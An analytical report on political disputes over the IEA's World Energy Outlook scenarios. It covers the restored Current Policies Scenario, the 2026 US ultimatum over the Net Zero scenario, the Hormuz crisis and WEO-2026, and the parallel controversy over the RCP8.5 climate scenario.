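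The comparison is less favourable for oil, the think tank's main subject. In WEO-2025 the IEA set its scenarios beside eight from other organizations. OPEC and the American agency projected oil demand of about 120 mb/d in 2050, above the CPS. ExxonMobil and the Japanese institute projected roughly flat demand, much like STEPS, and four European oil companies projected a fall to between 82 and 89 mb/d. ExxonMobil has no obvious reason to play down demand for its product, so its projection counts against the view that only the CPS is realistic.

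The scenario's history is another reason for doubt. The IEA reports that carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 are about 10 billion tonnes lower in this CPS than in the last version, which it modelled in 2019. That is a reduction of about a fifth in six years. New laws probably account for part of it, along with cheaper technology and a weaker economic outlook. Although governments do repeal laws, as the United States has shown, the world as a whole moved away from the old CPS path over those six years.

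Neither the CPS nor STEPS assumes that the Paris Agreement's objectives are met, but some praise for the CPS depends on the mistaken belief that STEPS does. The Institute for Energy Research, for example, welcomed the CPS as a scenario that "does not assume that the objectives of the Paris Climate Agreement are met".

### Which scenario the IEA put first

WEO-2025 presents the CPS first, then STEPS, then a chapter comparing the two. The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE) appears in chapter seven, after the chapter on access to energy. According to the IEA's table of contents, the CPS takes up about 52 pages, STEPS 56 and the NZE 42.

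Evans and his colleague Ho Woo Nam counted mentions per 100 pages and found STEPS slightly ahead of the CPS, with the NZE continuing to lose ground compared with earlier editions. Such a count can't distinguish a main finding from a passing comparison, but it agrees with the page numbers. The IEA gave the two exploratory scenarios nearly equal space, and the CPS gained most from its position.

The IEA's wording is inconsistent about which scenario represents a continuation of the present. The agency warns in the third chapter that the CPS is not business as usual, yet it subtitled that chapter "Expanding the world we know". It gave STEPS the subtitle "Stepping up the pace of change?" and called the comparison "Between continuity and change". A reader who skims these headings will think the CPS is the continuation. But the IEA also describes STEPS as the "prevailing direction of travel", which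 suggests the opposite, and often uses that scenario for examples in the overview.

In the foreword, Birol wrote that the world is "currently heading towards outcomes in the range of 2.5-3 °C", roughly the range between STEPS and the CPS. This treats the two scenarios as the likely limits of what will happen, although the report repeats that neither is a forecast. By contrast, S&P Global reported on publication day that oil would exceed $100 a barrel by 2050 in the IEA's "base scenario", meaning the CPS.

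## The 2026 fight over the net zero scenario

In February 2026, three months after the Current Policies Scenario (CPS) returned, US energy secretary Chris Wright told the IEA to drop its Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE) or lose the United States as a member. The agency had first published the NZE in full in 2021. The National Center for Energy Analytics, another American critic, had praised the return of the CPS but hoped its own work would push the agency to adopt "additional aspects of energy realism". In November the agency published a new World Energy Outlook that still contained the NZE.

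### Wright's ultimatum

Wright made his demand over three days in Paris. On Tuesday 17 February, at the French Institute of International Relations, he accused the IEA of behaving like a "climate advocacy organization" and threatened to leave it. *US threatens to quit International Energy Agency* (Le Gentil and Camut, 2026) also quotes him as saying, "We don't need a net-zero scenario, that's ridiculous, that's never going to happen." On Wednesday, as energy ministers began a two-day meeting at the agency, he told it to drop its net zero modelling. On Thursday he said the United States would use "all the pressure we have" to move the agency away from "this agenda" in about the next year. If that failed, the country would "sadly" become "an ex-member" (AFP, *US threatens to leave IEA if net zero focus remains*, 2026).

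Hernandez and Crellin (2026), in *US Energy Secretary Wright pressures IEA to quit net zero agenda*, called this a one-year deadline, although Wright's words were looser. It was also unclear what the agency had to do to meet the deadline. It could delete a scenario from one edition to the next, but an "agenda" might also include its tracking of climate pledges, its advice to governments and the ministers' 2022 decision to support countries in reaching net zero. The timing was clearer, because the 2026 WEO was the only edition from which the agency could drop the NZE within a year.

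Wright justified his demand by saying that there was a "0.0 percent chance" of reaching net zero by 2050 and that trying to reach it did harm. *IEA Meeting Ends Without Unity as US Pushes to Scrap Net Zero*, by Smith and Razzouk, reports that he blamed the goal for making energy more expensive. He also called the IEA a "cheer-leader" for an agenda that he said had absorbed $10 trillion of clean energy investment in a decade without tangible benefits.

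He had a good case that net zero by 2050 is unlikely, even if its chance is above zero. Hernandez and Crellin cite a UN estimate that the world would still warm by 2.3 °C to 2.5 °C if governments kept all their latest climate pledges. But the NZE is a normative scenario, so it doesn't have to be likely. A government can use it to see how far its plans are from a path to 1.5 °C.

Harm would be a better reason to remove the scenario, but the $10 trillion figure isn't evidence of harm. It doesn't measure how much of the spending, if any, the NZE caused, and people would have bought many of those solar panels anyway because they had become cheap. It is also hard to see how the spending had no tangible benefits when the panels are generating electricity.

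Wright's demand also went further than earlier American ones. Barrasso's staff had mainly wanted the agency to restore a scenario, and in 2025 Wright had mostly attacked the Stated Policies Scenario's (STEPS) projected peak in oil demand. In Paris he praised Fatih Birol for bringing back the CPS. Other members could accept that change easily, since they did not have to use the CPS. But deleting the NZE would have taken away a scenario many of them wanted.

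### The case for "all scenarios"

European leaders rejected the demand in public. President Emmanuel Macron told the meeting by video that an orderly move away from fossil fuels was "the path that Europe has chosen". Ed Miliband, Britain's energy secretary, called clean energy "the most secure and affordable" way to meet rising demand. Elisabeth Zehetner, Austria's energy secretary, said that Europe would not be "blackmailed" by the Trump administration into changing course (Schonhardt, 2026, *Europe defies Trump team over IEA climate fight*).

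The Europeans talked less about climate change and more about energy security than they had two years earlier, according to Argus Media's *IEA ministerial meeting split over energy transition* (2026). Roland Lescure, the French economy minister, said that France had no more oil than in the 1970s, so its main challenge was to replace fossil fuels. Wright wanted the agency to concentrate on energy security, and Lescure was arguing that an importing country becomes more secure by using less oil. This is a strong argument for clean energy but a weaker one for the NZE, because a country could also use an exploratory scenario to see how electric cars would reduce its imports.

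Sophie Hermans, the Dutch deputy prime minister and climate minister, who chaired the meeting, defended the scenario more directly. She told AFP that the IEA's task was to provide governments "with all scenarios", including net zero, so that they could understand the consequences of acting or not acting. Her argument holds even if the NZE is unlikely, and it also justifies publishing the CPS. Taken literally, it would also require the agency to publish the Announced Pledges Scenario (APS), which had been missing since the previous edition.

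Birol was more guarded, saying that the agency's credibility came from quantifying trends, not from supporting political positions. He attributed the return of the CPS to the agency's examination of data, though in November he had instead stressed growing uncertainty. He also said that being neutral "doesn't mean we don't take sides", because the agency was on the side of secure, affordable and sustainable energy.

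At the closing press conference, Birol promised that the agency would "continue to have multiple scenarios" and report the emissions in each. When reporters asked about the next WEO, he replied, "We have not yet even thought about this, to be honest with you." This could well have been true nine months before publication. But he did not say that he intended to keep the NZE, and his promise of multiple scenarios would have allowed him to drop it. He was probably avoiding a commitment that would anger either the Americans or the Europeans.

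### Why the ministers issued no joint text

Ministerial meetings since 2017 had ended with a communiqué, a joint statement that every member had to accept. This time the agency issued a chair's summary, which does not need unanimity. Hermans said this format allowed the summary to cover all the subjects on which ministers disagreed. People familiar with the matter told Smith and Razzouk that leading members had struggled to reconcile their views. Both explanations can be true, because a joint text would have had to leave out anything the United States refused to accept. The agency had sometimes issued chair's summaries before 2017, so the format did not mean that members could no longer work together. They also agreed on a joint declaration about critical minerals.

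Much had changed since the previous ministerial meeting, in February 2024. All 31 countries that were then members, including the United States under President Biden, agreed to that meeting's communiqué, according to the Government of Ireland's *Ireland oversees strong agreement on ambitious International Energy Communiqué* (2024). S&P Global (2024) reported that the ministers acknowledged the IEA's Net Zero Roadmap, the report series built around the NZE. They also adopted a version of its best-known finding. *IEA members add precision to talk of transitioning away from fossil fuels* (Stefanini, 2024) reports that they said that, on a path to net zero by 2050, the world would build no new unabated coal plants (those that do not capture their carbon dioxide) and would need no new conventional oil and gas projects with long lead times.

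The ministers kept the condition because they were describing what net zero would require. The Irish government, which had co-chaired the meeting, left out the condition when it said the text contained "commitments to bring to an end" such projects.

| | Communiqué, 2024 | Chair's summary, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | All 31 members | No unanimity needed |
| Length | 46 points | 25 paragraphs |
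| Net zero | A goal for 2050, which the ministers reaffirmed | A global transition, without a date, which a "large majority" highlighted |
| The IEA's net zero report | Acknowledged | Absent |
| Oil and gas | No new long lead-time projects needed on the way to net zero | "Continued importance of oil and gas" |

According to the IEA's summary (2026), a "large majority of Ministers" stressed the importance of the energy transition for combating climate change. *A quiet climate retreat at IEA* (Storrow and Schonhardt, 2026) points out that the summary does not identify the United States as part of the minority. The summary also gives no numbers. *IEA ministers expand critical minerals mandate, deepen global partnerships* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that ministers from 54 countries attended. The IEA had only 32 members, so the majority may have included countries without a vote.

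The summary's paragraph on climate refers to the outcomes of COP28, the UN conference held in Dubai, although Argus Media reported that the summary contained no reference to the UN climate agreements reached in Paris and Dubai. In the same paragraph, ministers call for work on energy security, renewables and emissions reductions "in line with the IEA's current focus". This is the closest the summary comes to a response to Wright. It contains no defence of the NZE, and the only scenario it names is ACCESS, which covers clean cooking, a part of the agency's work that Wright had praised.

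Wright claimed that many countries privately agreed with him. Outsiders can't check this, and the little public evidence is ambiguous. Hermans told Bloomberg that high costs were hurting some European industries, and that she did not want them to move to places where they could produce without cutting emissions. She was worried about the cost of climate policy, but that doesn't mean she wanted the IEA to stop modelling it.

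The unanimity rule let the United States block a joint statement on net zero, but it also makes older statements hard to undo. The IEA's *Shared Goals* (2024), which any country that wants to join must endorse, refers to helping the world reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The ministers welcomed Colombia as the next member, so Colombia would have to endorse the goal that Wright was calling a "destructive illusion". If changing the document also takes unanimity, as most of the board's decisions do, Wright would need the Europeans' agreement to remove the goal.

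### The war and the September threat

As the ministers left Paris, President Trump was threatening renewed military action against Iran. Birol said a "substantial" surplus in the oil market could soften any geopolitical shock. The war began at the end of February, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 mb/d of oil, largely stopped. By November the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil supply and 60 billion cubic metres of gas, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, a Reuters report. Averaged over the roughly 265 days since the war began, the oil losses come to

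2.8 billion ÷ 265 ≈ 10.6 million barrels a day,

or about ten times the surplus in 2025. Birol was making a forecast, unlike the agency's scenarios, and it proved far too optimistic.

The crisis, which the IEA called the largest energy supply shock in history, made the agency's original job of preparing for oil emergencies urgent again. On 20 March it published a report on protecting households and businesses. The Strait of Hormuz was still closed in mid-August, when the agency sharply cut its forecast of oil demand for the year, according to CNA's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand forecast again as Hormuz remains shut* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA chief expects energy crisis to persist into 2027* reports that Birol said in October he expected the crisis to continue into 2027.

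Wright had wanted the IEA to concentrate on energy security, but the war did not settle the argument in his favour, because the two sides had already disagreed in February about what security required. The IEA's yearly investment report, *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026), found that countries were turning to new supply routes and energy sources at home. Birol expected electricity to make "even stronger inroads", according to Argus Media. Switching to electricity makes sense for a country that imports oil and can generate its own power. The United States exports oil and gas, so its government has more reason to conclude that buyers need suppliers outside the Gulf.

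Wright maintained his threat despite the emergency. On 23 September, at an event in New York, he said, "We're either going to reform the IEA or we will leave the IEA", and added that he strongly preferred reform. *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026), a Reuters report carried by OE Digital, quotes him as wanting the agency to focus on its core mission and "not scenarios that are more politically popular". Removing a scenario because one government dislikes it would also be a political decision.

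He had told Bloomberg almost the same thing in July 2025. Repeating the threat for fourteen months without acting on it had made it less convincing, but it was still credible because Trump had announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave the 1992 treaty that underpins international climate negotiations.

### What the agency published in November

The IEA released WEO-2026 on 19 November, near the end of the COP31 climate conference in Turkey, to which the United States sent no delegation. The main scenarios were again the CPS, STEPS and the NZE. The two exploratory scenarios each had a chapter, as in the previous edition. The agency kept the NZE, which Wright wanted it to drop, in the only edition due before his deadline.

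The warming figures hardly changed. Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026) reports that policies in force or firmly planned lead to warming of between 2.5 °C and 2.9 °C. These figures match the results for STEPS and the CPS a year earlier. Evans writes that the world is on course for "at least" 2.4 °C. This slightly lower figure may come from the edition's new case on responses to the war. In the NZE, warming returns to 1.5 °C by 2100 after exceeding it.

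Birol said that he saw no "credible pathway" for the energy world to return to the way it was, and told Reuters that it would "never be the same again". Yet the agency's main scenarios had changed little since before the war. The policy-inclusion rules explain much of this, because the modellers can't include governments' reactions to the crisis in the CPS or STEPS until they become laws or firm plans. Readers who heard Birol would still expect a bigger change than those scenarios contain.

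The agency dealt with this by adding the Additional Response Case, in which governments and markets respond to prolonged disruption with faster electrification, more efficient energy use and fewer fuel imports. In this case, oil demand is 97 mb/d in 2035, compared with just over 101 mb/d in STEPS, and falls to 85 mb/d by 2050. Electric vehicles displace more than 11 mb/d of oil. Gas demand is over 300 billion cubic metres lower than in STEPS.

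The Jerusalem Post's title attributes the fall in oil demand to the war, but most of the fall depends on what governments do next. The fall is also 4% only relative to STEPS in 2035, and is about 3% relative to actual 2024 demand of about 100 mb/d.

In this case, the need to ship oil through the Strait of Hormuz drops from 20 mb/d before the crisis to 8.5 mb/d in 2030 and less than 2 mb/d in 2035. That reduction of more than 18 mb/d is over four times the 4.4 mb/d difference in demand between the case and STEPS. Even if the whole 4.4 mb/d came out of Gulf shipments, other routes or suppliers would have to account for about three-quarters of the change. The Middle East is still the world's largest oil exporter in the case, which suggests that many of the barrels leave by routes that avoid the strait. Pipelines and ports therefore probably contribute more to energy security here than electric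 cars do.

The case also gives readers a path between STEPS and the NZE, which they had lacked since the agency dropped the APS. It is much less ambitious than the last APS, with oil demand in 2050 about 31 mb/d higher. The motive is energy security rather than climate promises, so Wright would find it harder to argue that the modelling lies outside the agency's mission. There is no evidence that the IEA designed the case with him in mind, and the war was reason enough to produce it.

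Evans reports that in this edition the agency also focused strongly for the first time on "useful energy", meaning the heat, motion and light that people get from fuel or electricity. This could affect how important fossil fuels look. A petrol engine wastes most of the energy in its fuel, while an electric motor wastes little. Statistics on total energy include the wasted energy, so they give fossil fuels a larger share than statistics on useful energy do.

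The NZE's survival drew less attention than its possible removal had in February. The Reuters story on the new edition, for instance, is mostly about the war and does not mention the NZE or Wright's deadline.

### American membership and the next director

The United States was still a member when the edition came out. The web page for the IEA's *The Current Policies Scenario* (2026), a chapter of WEO-2026, lists it among 32 member countries and Colombia as still in the process of joining. Wright's "next year or so" ends in early 2027 or somewhat later if it began in February 2026, and the agency will not normally publish another WEO until autumn 2027.

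Wright told reporters in February that China might gain influence over the agency if the United States left, "which is why our goal is not to withdraw". The danger is less immediate than he suggested, because China is only an association country and has no vote, but it could still become more important to the agency as a source of data or money. Wright also weakened his threat to leave by publicly telling the other members that leaving would hurt the United States.

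Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterm elections, according to *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026). The new Congress is less likely to cut funding for the International Energy Agency, as House Republicans had sought to do in 2025. But Trump remains in office, and his administration had already fallen behind on its payments to the agency without such a law.

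Birol's third term ends in 2027. In February, Wright said the United States was "undecided or neutral" about who should lead the agency and cared more about the mission. The board must choose the executive director unanimously, so the United States can block a candidate who insists on keeping the NZE, or refuse Birol another term, but only if it is still a member when the board decides.

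## What the disputes have in common

Peak oil researchers, solar analysts, climate investors and American Republicans have all tried to change the WEO, often in opposite directions. The table compares what they wanted with what the IEA did. It also includes the removal of the Current Policies Scenario (CPS) in 2020, which nobody had publicly campaigned for.

| Dispute | Who objected | What they wanted changed | Leverage | What the IEA did | Reason it gave |
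|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil supply, 2009 | An anonymous official, peak oil researchers | A number | Publicity | Kept the number, but chose a new main scenario in 2010 | The charges were groundless; governments had made new pledges |
| Solar power, from 2015 | Solar researchers, campaigners | Assumptions about cost and growth | Publicity | Kept additions nearly flat, but revised financing costs in 2020 | The WEO is not a forecast |
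| 1.5 °C, 2018–2021 | Campaigners, investors, scientists | A missing scenario, the order and a name | Publicity, investors, later the COP26 presidency | Changed the name and added the net zero scenario (NZE), but did not make it central | Growing attention to net zero |
| Removal of the CPS, 2020 | Nobody in public | – | – | Dropped the CPS | The pandemic |
| Peak demand, 2021–2024 | OPEC, Republicans in Congress | A number and a missing scenario | Hints about funding | Kept the peaks and left the CPS out | The CPS was never neutral |
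| Return of the CPS, 2025 | Republicans in Congress, then the Trump administration | A missing scenario and a number | Money, membership | Restored the CPS and put it first | The end of the energy crisis, later "growing uncertainties" |
| Net zero, 2026 | The US energy secretary | The presence of a scenario | Membership, late payments, a veto over joint statements | Kept the NZE | It would continue to have multiple scenarios |

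There are only a few disputes, and they aren't independent, because the outcome of one often led to the next. They can still show which generalizations are wrong.

### The default scenario attracts the objections

Until 2026 the critics mostly attacked whichever scenario readers took as the default. In the text carried by Common Dreams (2019), investors and campaigners complained that decision-makers treated the future the IEA emphasised as "the default, most likely outcome".

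The history of the CPS supports this explanation. From 2010 to 2019 it was a secondary scenario, and campaigners largely ignored it, even though it had the highest fossil fuel use in the report. When it returned in 2025 at the front of the report, they attacked it immediately. Eco-Business' *More fossil fuels by 2050?* reported that experts were cautioning investors about a "misrepresentative" scenario. The scenario's position had changed more than its content, although the suspicion that Washington was behind its return gave campaigners a new reason to object.

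A similar dispute arose in Australia over the government's projections of the country's emissions. According to RenewEconomy's *How energy and emission projections and scenarios distort climate debate*, most critics focused on the baseline, "seemingly without noticing" the other scenarios or looking closely at the baseline's assumptions.

The 2026 dispute fits this pattern worst. Hardly anyone expected the NZE to come true, but campaigners and at least one large bank had begun judging oil projects against it. A better generalization is that people fight over a scenario once they believe others are using it to make decisions. That scenario is usually, but not always, the default one.

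The campaigners and the agency's opponents on the oil side both believe that the IEA's reports influence investment. Axios' *IEA's reports spark a metaphysical debate over the energy future* (2019) described a disagreement over whether the reports reflect investment trends or shape them, and noted that several experts rejected the campaigners' view that they shape them. We Mean Business Coalition's *IEA forecasts risk stalling low-carbon momentum* repeated the campaigners' warning of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which the investor George Soros calls "reflexivity". On the oil side, National Center for Energy Analytics' *Energy Delusions* credits the IEA's reputation with influencing "trillions of dollars in investment decisions". Neither side has shown an effect of that size, but each has reason to fight as long as it thinks the other's preferred scenario influences investment.

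### Why disclaimers fail

The IEA has long said that none of its scenarios is a forecast, but readers still treat them as forecasts. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen, 2021) offers an explanation based on the work of sociologist Jens Beckert. People who must make decisions about an unknowable future adopt a convincing picture of it and act as if it were true. If everyone relies on the same picture, their plans fit together, and nobody is much to blame when it turns out wrong. A scenario can serve this purpose without being accurate, as long as people find it credible.

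This explains why the WEO's standing suffered so little from a decade of large errors in its solar projections, which baffled critics of those projections. It also explains why a better scenario from a less respected source may not replace the WEO's. Göke and colleagues cite a study in which researchers avoided citing an environmental organization's scenario because it would not "look serious", although they had no complaint about its quality.

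The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how much a disclaimer or a name changes how people read a scenario. Researchers could test this by showing people the same oil projection labelled "current policies", "business as usual" or "scenario A", with and without a warning, and asking how likely they think it is. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, so claims about the effect of a name, including Greg Muttitt's about the CPS, rest mostly on examples.

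The closest evidence is about the IPCC, which, like the IEA, doesn't say how likely its scenarios are. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* reports a survey that asked 211 IPCC authors for their own estimates. Most doubted that the world would hold warming well below 2 °C, though they were more optimistic about reaching net zero carbon dioxide emissions in the second half of the century. Their estimates correlated strongly with what they thought their colleagues believed, and those with extreme views thought they were closer to the average than they were. If specialists tend to assume that others share their views, other readers may well supply their own probability for a scenario that lacks one and assume that the publisher agrees.

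The press coverage of WEO-2025 fits this pattern least well, since The Irish Times and Carbon Brief both put the condition in their headlines. That edition had two exploratory scenarios of almost equal length, so a journalist could hardly report one without saying what it assumed. A prominent rival scenario may work better than a disclaimer at getting the assumptions reported, though two headlines are weak evidence.

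### Adding a scenario is easier than changing the model

Critics who wanted a different number or assumption waited longest. The Energy Watch Group published its solar study in September 2015, and the agency revised its assumptions about financing costs in October 2020. The investors who wrote in April 2019 got a partial 1.5 °C scenario after 18 months and a detailed one after 25. Republicans asked for the Current Policies Scenario in March 2024, and within about a year they had a promise of it.

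One reason is that outsiders can see which scenarios a report contains but usually can't see what drives the results. Göke and colleagues describe a case from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria. Bill Keepin, who worked there, found that its energy model was needlessly complex. Simple calculations from a few assumptions largely reproduced its results, and small changes to those assumptions changed the results considerably. An outsider could not have done this analysis. Brian Wynne, who wrote about the model with Keepin, concluded that such models were "symbolic vehicles for gaining authority". That is too harsh a judgment of the IEA's model, which has been accurate on total energy demand, but outsiders have a similar problem getting access to it.

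Changing a model also means admitting an error. Corporate Knights' *Flawed forecasts* reports that the IEA adopted historical cost data, but not projections, from the International Renewable Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that promotes renewables. The IEA could therefore improve its historical data without changing its own projections.

Still, the model did change. According to a Carbon Brief article republished by Resilience (2020), the main scenario in WEO-2020 had 43% more solar output in 2040 than the IEA had expected two years earlier, partly because new analysis showed that solar power was 20–50% cheaper than the agency had thought. This is the clearest exception, and it conceded more to the solar critics than any new scenario would have. Another is the later increases in projected gas use, which moved towards the Republicans' position. The IEA did not present either revision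 as a reply to its critics.

The list of scenarios is also easy to change mainly when the demand is for an addition. The IEA added the NZE and restored the CPS after public demands, but it refused to delete the NZE and never made a climate scenario central. It dropped the CPS in 2020 and the pledges scenario in 2025, but no public campaign had asked it to. An addition gives one side a scenario to cite without taking away the other side's. *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*, from the clean energy research group RMI, described the range in WEO-2025 as the widest ever and then immediately recommended the net zero scenario.

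Göke and colleagues expect this kind of caution from public bodies, whose scenarios tend to avoid novelty and reflect political consensus so that people will accept them. The IEA's members no longer agree on climate policy, and publishing several scenarios is a way for the agency to continue its work without a consensus.

### Each side picks its errors

People who agree on little else have cited Lopez, Keiner and Breyer's review of thirty editions, discussed earlier. pv magazine, which covers the solar industry, used it to show that the IEA had underestimated solar power. Roger Pielke Jr. used it in *Hits and Misses*, written for AEI, a free-market American think tank, to argue that the normative scenarios had missed. Both claims could be correct, although a normative scenario can miss simply because governments didn't pursue its goal.

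Researchers have looked for a single bias behind the errors. Mohn's *The gravity of status quo* (2020) found a bias towards the status quo in the WEO and left open whether it was accidental or served the interests of member governments and the energy industry. Carrington and Stephenson's *The politics of energy scenarios* (2018) had already asked whether conservative projections by the IEA and others were holding back renewable energy. An expert workshop on British energy scenarios, written up by the Tyndall Centre (2026), also discussed "status quo bias" in institutions, along with overestimated carbon capture and underestimated renewables.

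A status quo bias fits the flat solar projections well and the high oil projections of the early 2000s fairly well. It fits the period after Mohn's review badly, because from 2022 the main scenario had all three fossil fuels levelling off and critics accused the agency of expecting too much change. The agency's reliance on government plans could explain both kinds of error. CICERO, a Norwegian climate research institute, is more sympathetic in *Oil & gas in a low carbon world*, saying that the IEA had done badly on solar and wind, but also on carbon capture and China, and doubting that anyone else had been particularly good.

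Some critics reported results that weakened their own side's case. The Uppsala researchers accepted the IEA's figures for declining fields and new discoveries, and Muttitt called WEO-2025 "good analysis". Both had examined the modelling in detail, which may have made it harder for them to attribute every number to the same bias.

### Whether concessions invite more demands

Critics kept pressing the IEA after it changed its scenarios. When it renamed its main scenario in 2019, the investors wrote again within a week. When WEO-2020 included a partial net zero scenario, the Energy Watch Group acknowledged improvements but titled its article *The World Energy Outlook 2020 leads us towards the collapse of human civilization*. When the CPS returned, the National Center for Energy Analytics asked for more "energy realism", and three months later Wright demanded the end of the NZE.

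Further demands followed refusals as well as concessions. Fatih Birol's rejection of the Republicans' request in April 2024 was followed by a longer report, threats to funding and a threat to leave the agency. Most of the investors' second letter repeated unmet requests from their first. The concession on the NZE was partial at first, so critics could reasonably ask for the rest. Evans noted in 2021 that the NZE had joined the agency's core scenarios, but that the data tables gave only global figures for it, while the other scenarios also had regional ones.

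Only the American demands clearly grew, from restoring a scenario to removing one. But the first came from a senator's staff and the later one from an energy secretary with a broader complaint about the agency's purpose, so the demands might have grown without the concession. The idea that concessions lead to larger demands fits the events of 2010 worst. The IEA retired the Reference Scenario and published a lower projection for crude oil, and the peak oil movement did not follow with a larger campaign over scenarios. It is clearer that concessions did little to protect the agency from further disputes.

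### Campaigners' leverage and governments' leverage

Campaigners could embarrass the IEA, and did more damage when insurers and pension funds signed their letters, because investors are among the readers who give the WEO its authority. But campaigners had nothing they could withhold from the agency. Their publicity worked best when it persuaded a government to make a request. Their largest success, the full net zero scenario, came after the British presidency of COP26 requested the study.

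Member governments can put pressure on the IEA by withholding money, refusing consent or leaving. OPEC's members can do none of these, and the agency made no visible concessions to them, although their complaint about peak demand was much the same as Washington's. American money is a modest share of the budget, but losing it would hurt, and if the United States left, the agency would also lose its largest oil producer. Refusing consent is more useful for blocking action than for bringing about change. In 2026 the United States could stop a joint statement, but it could not make the other members ask for the NZE's removal.

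The same government therefore probably got its way in 2025 and failed, at least for the time being, in 2026. The difference came more from what it demanded than from its threat, which had become more explicit. Many other members wanted to keep the NZE, and they too could refuse consent or withhold money.

Companies and governments can also influence scenarios less openly. Muttitt pointed out in 2018 that the WEO's authors included staff on loan from oil companies. This doesn't show that the companies controlled the scenarios, but it gave them access that few campaigners had. Governments may influence a scenario without asking for anything, if its authors anticipate what they will accept. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) observes that in the standard scenarios used in climate research, poor countries catch up with rich ones and "world peace breaks out". A government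 that accepted a report projecting economic stagnation in its region might seem to be admitting that its policies had failed. It is reasonable to suspect that authors avoid such projections for this reason, but optimistic economists could produce the same scenarios without any pressure.

Both camps also appealed to the agency's mandate. The 2019 campaigners quoted its commitment to "reliable, affordable and clean energy", while American critics appealed to its original purpose of protecting oil supplies. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Recapping a Respectful Dialogue About IEA Analysis* describes the resulting argument, in which the oil analyst Bob McNally criticized the agency's change of mission in the Wall Street Journal. The agency's members had endorsed both purposes, so the mandate could not settle which scenario to publish.

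Critics can also build a rival scenario. Stefan Aykut's research on energy forecasting, including *Reassembling Energy Policy*, compares Germany with France. As Göke and colleagues summarise it, German critics of nuclear power succeeded partly because they based their scenarios on official economic forecasts, which left the other side less to dispute. Their French counterparts used rigid assumptions about energy consumption and failed. The IEA's critics rarely built a successful rival scenario. OPEC and oil companies publish outlooks, but readers know their interests, and most campaigners preferred to change the scenario that officials already trusted.

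### The case of RCP8.5

Climate scientists have had a similar dispute over RCP8.5, though it involved no membership fees or threat to leave. RCP8.5 is one of four "representative concentration pathways" that researchers developed around 2011 to give climate models common inputs. The 8.5 is the extra energy the Earth would be absorbing by 2100, in watts per square metre, because of human emissions. In RCP8.5, carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use grows fivefold by the end of the century. The IPCC's best estimate was that this would warm the world by 4.3 °C in 2081–2100, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*.

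RCP8.5 was a baseline, meaning that it assumed no climate policy. It was unusually high, at about the 90th percentile of the baselines published at the time. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, write that other baselines were equally plausible and that some had emissions as low as RCP4.5, one of the middle pathways. They blame a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. RCP8.5 went from being "a world without climate policy" to "the world without climate policy", and many papers called it business as usual.

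Even the percentile was easy to misread. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that being in the top tenth of published scenarios doesn't mean a scenario has a 10% chance of happening, because researchers didn't design the scenarios to be equally likely.

The case of RCP8.5 is evidence against the idea that names cause the disputes. "RCP8.5" is about as neutral as a name can be, but readers wanted a default scenario and labelled it as one themselves.

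Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned RCP8.5's coal use in 2017. In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome, though they did not ask anyone to stop studying it. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, objected to the argument the day it appeared. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, called RCP8.5 "neither problematic nor misleading", and some scientists argued that it still matched the world's cumulative emissions. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but found the point "just not very substantive".

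The choice of baseline affects how much climate policy seems to achieve, as Barrasso's staff had argued about the WEO, although Schmidt was right that a new label wouldn't alter the physics. Hausfather and colleagues put expected warming in 2100 at about 2.8 °C. That is 1.7 °C less than in RCP8.5 and 0.7 °C less than the average baseline of about 3.5 °C, so treating the extreme case as normal more than doubles the apparent progress.

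The Trump administration took up the scientists' objection. Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term, had called for the US Environmental Protection Agency to stop using scenarios based on RCP8.5. The White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order of 23 May 2025, cites the scenario as an example of government agencies using science in a "highly misleading manner". It notes that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as likely. A fact sheet reproduced by The American Presidency Project is more openly political, saying that agencies had used the scenario to justify policies that "hamper the American energy industry".

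The order's criticism is fairly mild, as The New Republic acknowledged. The magazine also wrote that the White House had listed RCP8.5 as an example of falsified data, but the order mentions falsification separately. Although Pielke is one of the best-known critics of RCP8.5, he faulted the order's description of it in *What is a "Worst Case" Climate Scenario?*

The rule in the order is also more careful than the demand Wright later made in Paris. Federal employees must be open about how likely a scenario is, and may rely on "highly unlikely" ones only where the law requires it or they are otherwise pertinent. The order doesn't apply to the IEA, but under the same standard the agency could keep the NZE, since a path to net zero is pertinent to a government that wants to reach it. The agency would also have to say how likely the CPS is.

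Climate researchers replaced the scenario in April 2026. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) judged the highest emissions in the previous set "implausible" because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emission trends. They also found that many of the lowest pathways no longer matched events. Testing both ends of the range was more consistent than the IEA's decision in 2020 to test only the CPS.

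Changing the list of scenarios took nine years from the 2017 criticism. Climate models take a lot of computing power to run, and the previous round took from 2015 to 2020 to get from the scenario data to the final model runs. A scenario that hundreds of studies have used is hard to abandon, even when no government defends it.

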